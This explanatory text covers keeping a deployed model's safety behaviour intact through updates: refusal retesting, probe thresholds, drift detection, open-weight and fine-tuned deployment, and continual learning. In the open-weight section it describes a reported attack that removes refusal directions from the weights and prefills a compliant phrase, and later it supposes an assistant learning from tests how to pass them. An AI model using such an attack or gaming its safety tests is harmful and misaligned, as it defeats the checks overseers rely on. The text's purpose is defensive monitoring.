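Suppose that in March the new model refuses 96% of harmful requests with reasoning on but only 89% with it off, and its answers average 97 tokens. The safety lead has it trained briefly on 50 safety examples. Refusals rise to at least 96% in both settings, but the average answer lengthens to 104 tokens. Retuning the brevity edit cuts that to 83 tokens, and the model still refuses 96% of harmful requests when retested. The probe now flags 31 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. After its threshold is reset, it catches 74% of harmful prompts, so the model can start serving 5% of traffic.

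The order of repairs matters. Retraining can change the whole model, an edit usually changes less of it, and a new threshold does not change it at all. If the engineers had set the threshold first, they would have had to set it again after each of the other repairs.

Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. The final decision should therefore be based on results from prompts that nobody used while choosing a repair. The safety lead should not belong to the team that wants to ship the update. After two failed repairs, last month's model stays in service. The engineer on call can go back to it at any time without asking for permission.

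Each recheck should compare the updated model with the one that originally passed, as well as with last month's. Kaplan's test on resource-seeking could reliably detect changes of about 3 points with reasoning on, and detecting changes half that size would take four times as many questions. If the model lost 2 points a month, a test that detects 3-point changes would probably miss each monthly drop, even though the total after a year would be 24 points.

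### Other ways of deploying a model

Developers who release their weights can no longer run this loop after release. Before release, they can fine-tune the model in the ways users are likely to and measure how well the behaviour is preserved. Anyone who hosts a modified version can start a new loop, and the method in *Watch the Weights* suits this case because it needs only the original and modified weights. The same access also helps attackers. Zhong and Raghunathan raised the success rate of harmful requests against one safety-trained model from 9.6% to 82.1% by removing the directions the method found and starting each answer with a compliant phrase.

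A company that fine-tunes models for its customers keeps control of the weights but may have thousands of versions to check. *TRACE* (2026) notes that repeating the full safety training for each would cost too much. Cheaper options include training briefly on a few safety examples or applying a stored safety vector. Because the company runs the training, it can also apply preventative steering or a safety constraint to every job. It can reserve human review for versions that fail an automatic test. Customers can reasonably set their own targets for length and tone, while the company sets those for refusals. A lender would still have to supply its own fair-lending test.

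If a model learns while people use it, developers can't wait for a monthly update to recheck it. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object to refusals, usually for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learned from their satisfaction, it would gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacked it. Frequent testing could make matters worse, because the assistant might learn from the tests how to pass them. The essay proposes logging what the model learns, keeping safety behaviours in parts of the network that do not change, and checking after every batch of updates whether the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. According to the essay, none of these proposals is fully developed.

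Slow tests also reduce the margin for error. If refusals fell by half a point a day and a full test took four days, the operator would have to act at least two points before the limit. It is safer to let one copy of the model learn while users talk to a frozen copy, and to replace the frozen copy only when the new one passes. The operator can then use the monthly schedule with a shorter cycle, but users have to wait a few days to benefit from what the model has learned.
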